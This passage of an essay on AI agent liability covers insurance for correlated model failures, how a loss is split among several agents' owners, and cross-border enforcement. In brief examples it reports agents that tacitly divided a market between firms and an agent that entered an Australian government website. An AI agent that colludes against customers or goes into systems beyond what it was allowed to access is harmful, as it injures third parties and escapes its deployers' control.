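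Insurance is also harder to provide when many deployers use the same model, because their failures can happen together. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year and their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all 1,000 use the same model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. The average is the same, but an insurer that holds enough money for 20 claims would fail in the year with 1,000. Insurers could limit how many users of one model they cover, or governments could pay for losses above a ceiling. Government cover would again weaken the incentive to prevent the worst harms unless developers paid for it in proportion to their risk.

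### Harm that several owners cause together

Liability can recreate the free-riding problem when several agents contribute to one harm. Suppose a small seller's website can handle two shopping agents at once but not three. Agents from three households arrive together, the site crashes, and the seller loses 900 dollars. Any one household could have prevented the crash by slowing its agent down, at a cost of at least 400 dollars in missed bargains.

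If a court divides a loss of 900 dollars equally among three owners, each pays 300. None will spend 400 dollars to prevent the loss, even though doing so would save the three of them 900. Each share shrinks as the group grows, much as a contributor's return shrinks in a larger public goods game.

A court could let the seller collect the full 900 dollars from any one of the three owners. This helps a victim who can find only one of them, but if the owners then divide the bill among themselves, each again expects to pay 300. The court could instead make each owner pay the full 900 and give the surplus to the state. Preventing the crash would then be worthwhile for any of them, though each would still prefer that another did it. A third approach puts the whole loss on the owner who could have prevented it most cheaply. That owner then has a clear reason to act, but the court has to work out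 which owner that was.

Agents can sometimes cause harm together even when no single agent does anything that looks wrong. In the simulated market where two firms' agents divided the products between them, the agents could not communicate, and each firm could truthfully deny that it had agreed to anything. A regulator that can observe the whole market is more likely to notice such harm than a customer who pays slightly more.

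### Agents that cross borders

An agent from OpenAI, a Californian company, entered an Australian government website without anyone at the company choosing Australia as a target. The Australian authorities could pressure OpenAI because it wants customers, investments and favourable copyright rules there. They would have had much less influence over a developer with no business in the country. A deployer can also move its agents to another jurisdiction more easily than a factory owner can move a factory.

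The EU's AI Act covers some foreign firms, including those that sell into the European market or whose systems' output is used there. Firms that value the market more than they dislike the obligations have a reason to comply. Governments could extend this approach by requiring foreign developers to carry insurance with a local insurer, which victims could sue in their own country. Platforms and payment services could refuse agents without proof of insurance.

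These admission requirements would not stop an agent that attacks a website from outside, because it never asks for admission. The victim would then depend on the country where the agent's owner lives to help investigate and to enforce any judgment. Australia could promise a new domestic law to close the gap left by OpenAI's 83-day silence, but it would need other governments' cooperation to impose a reporting duty on every developer whose agents might reach an Australian website.
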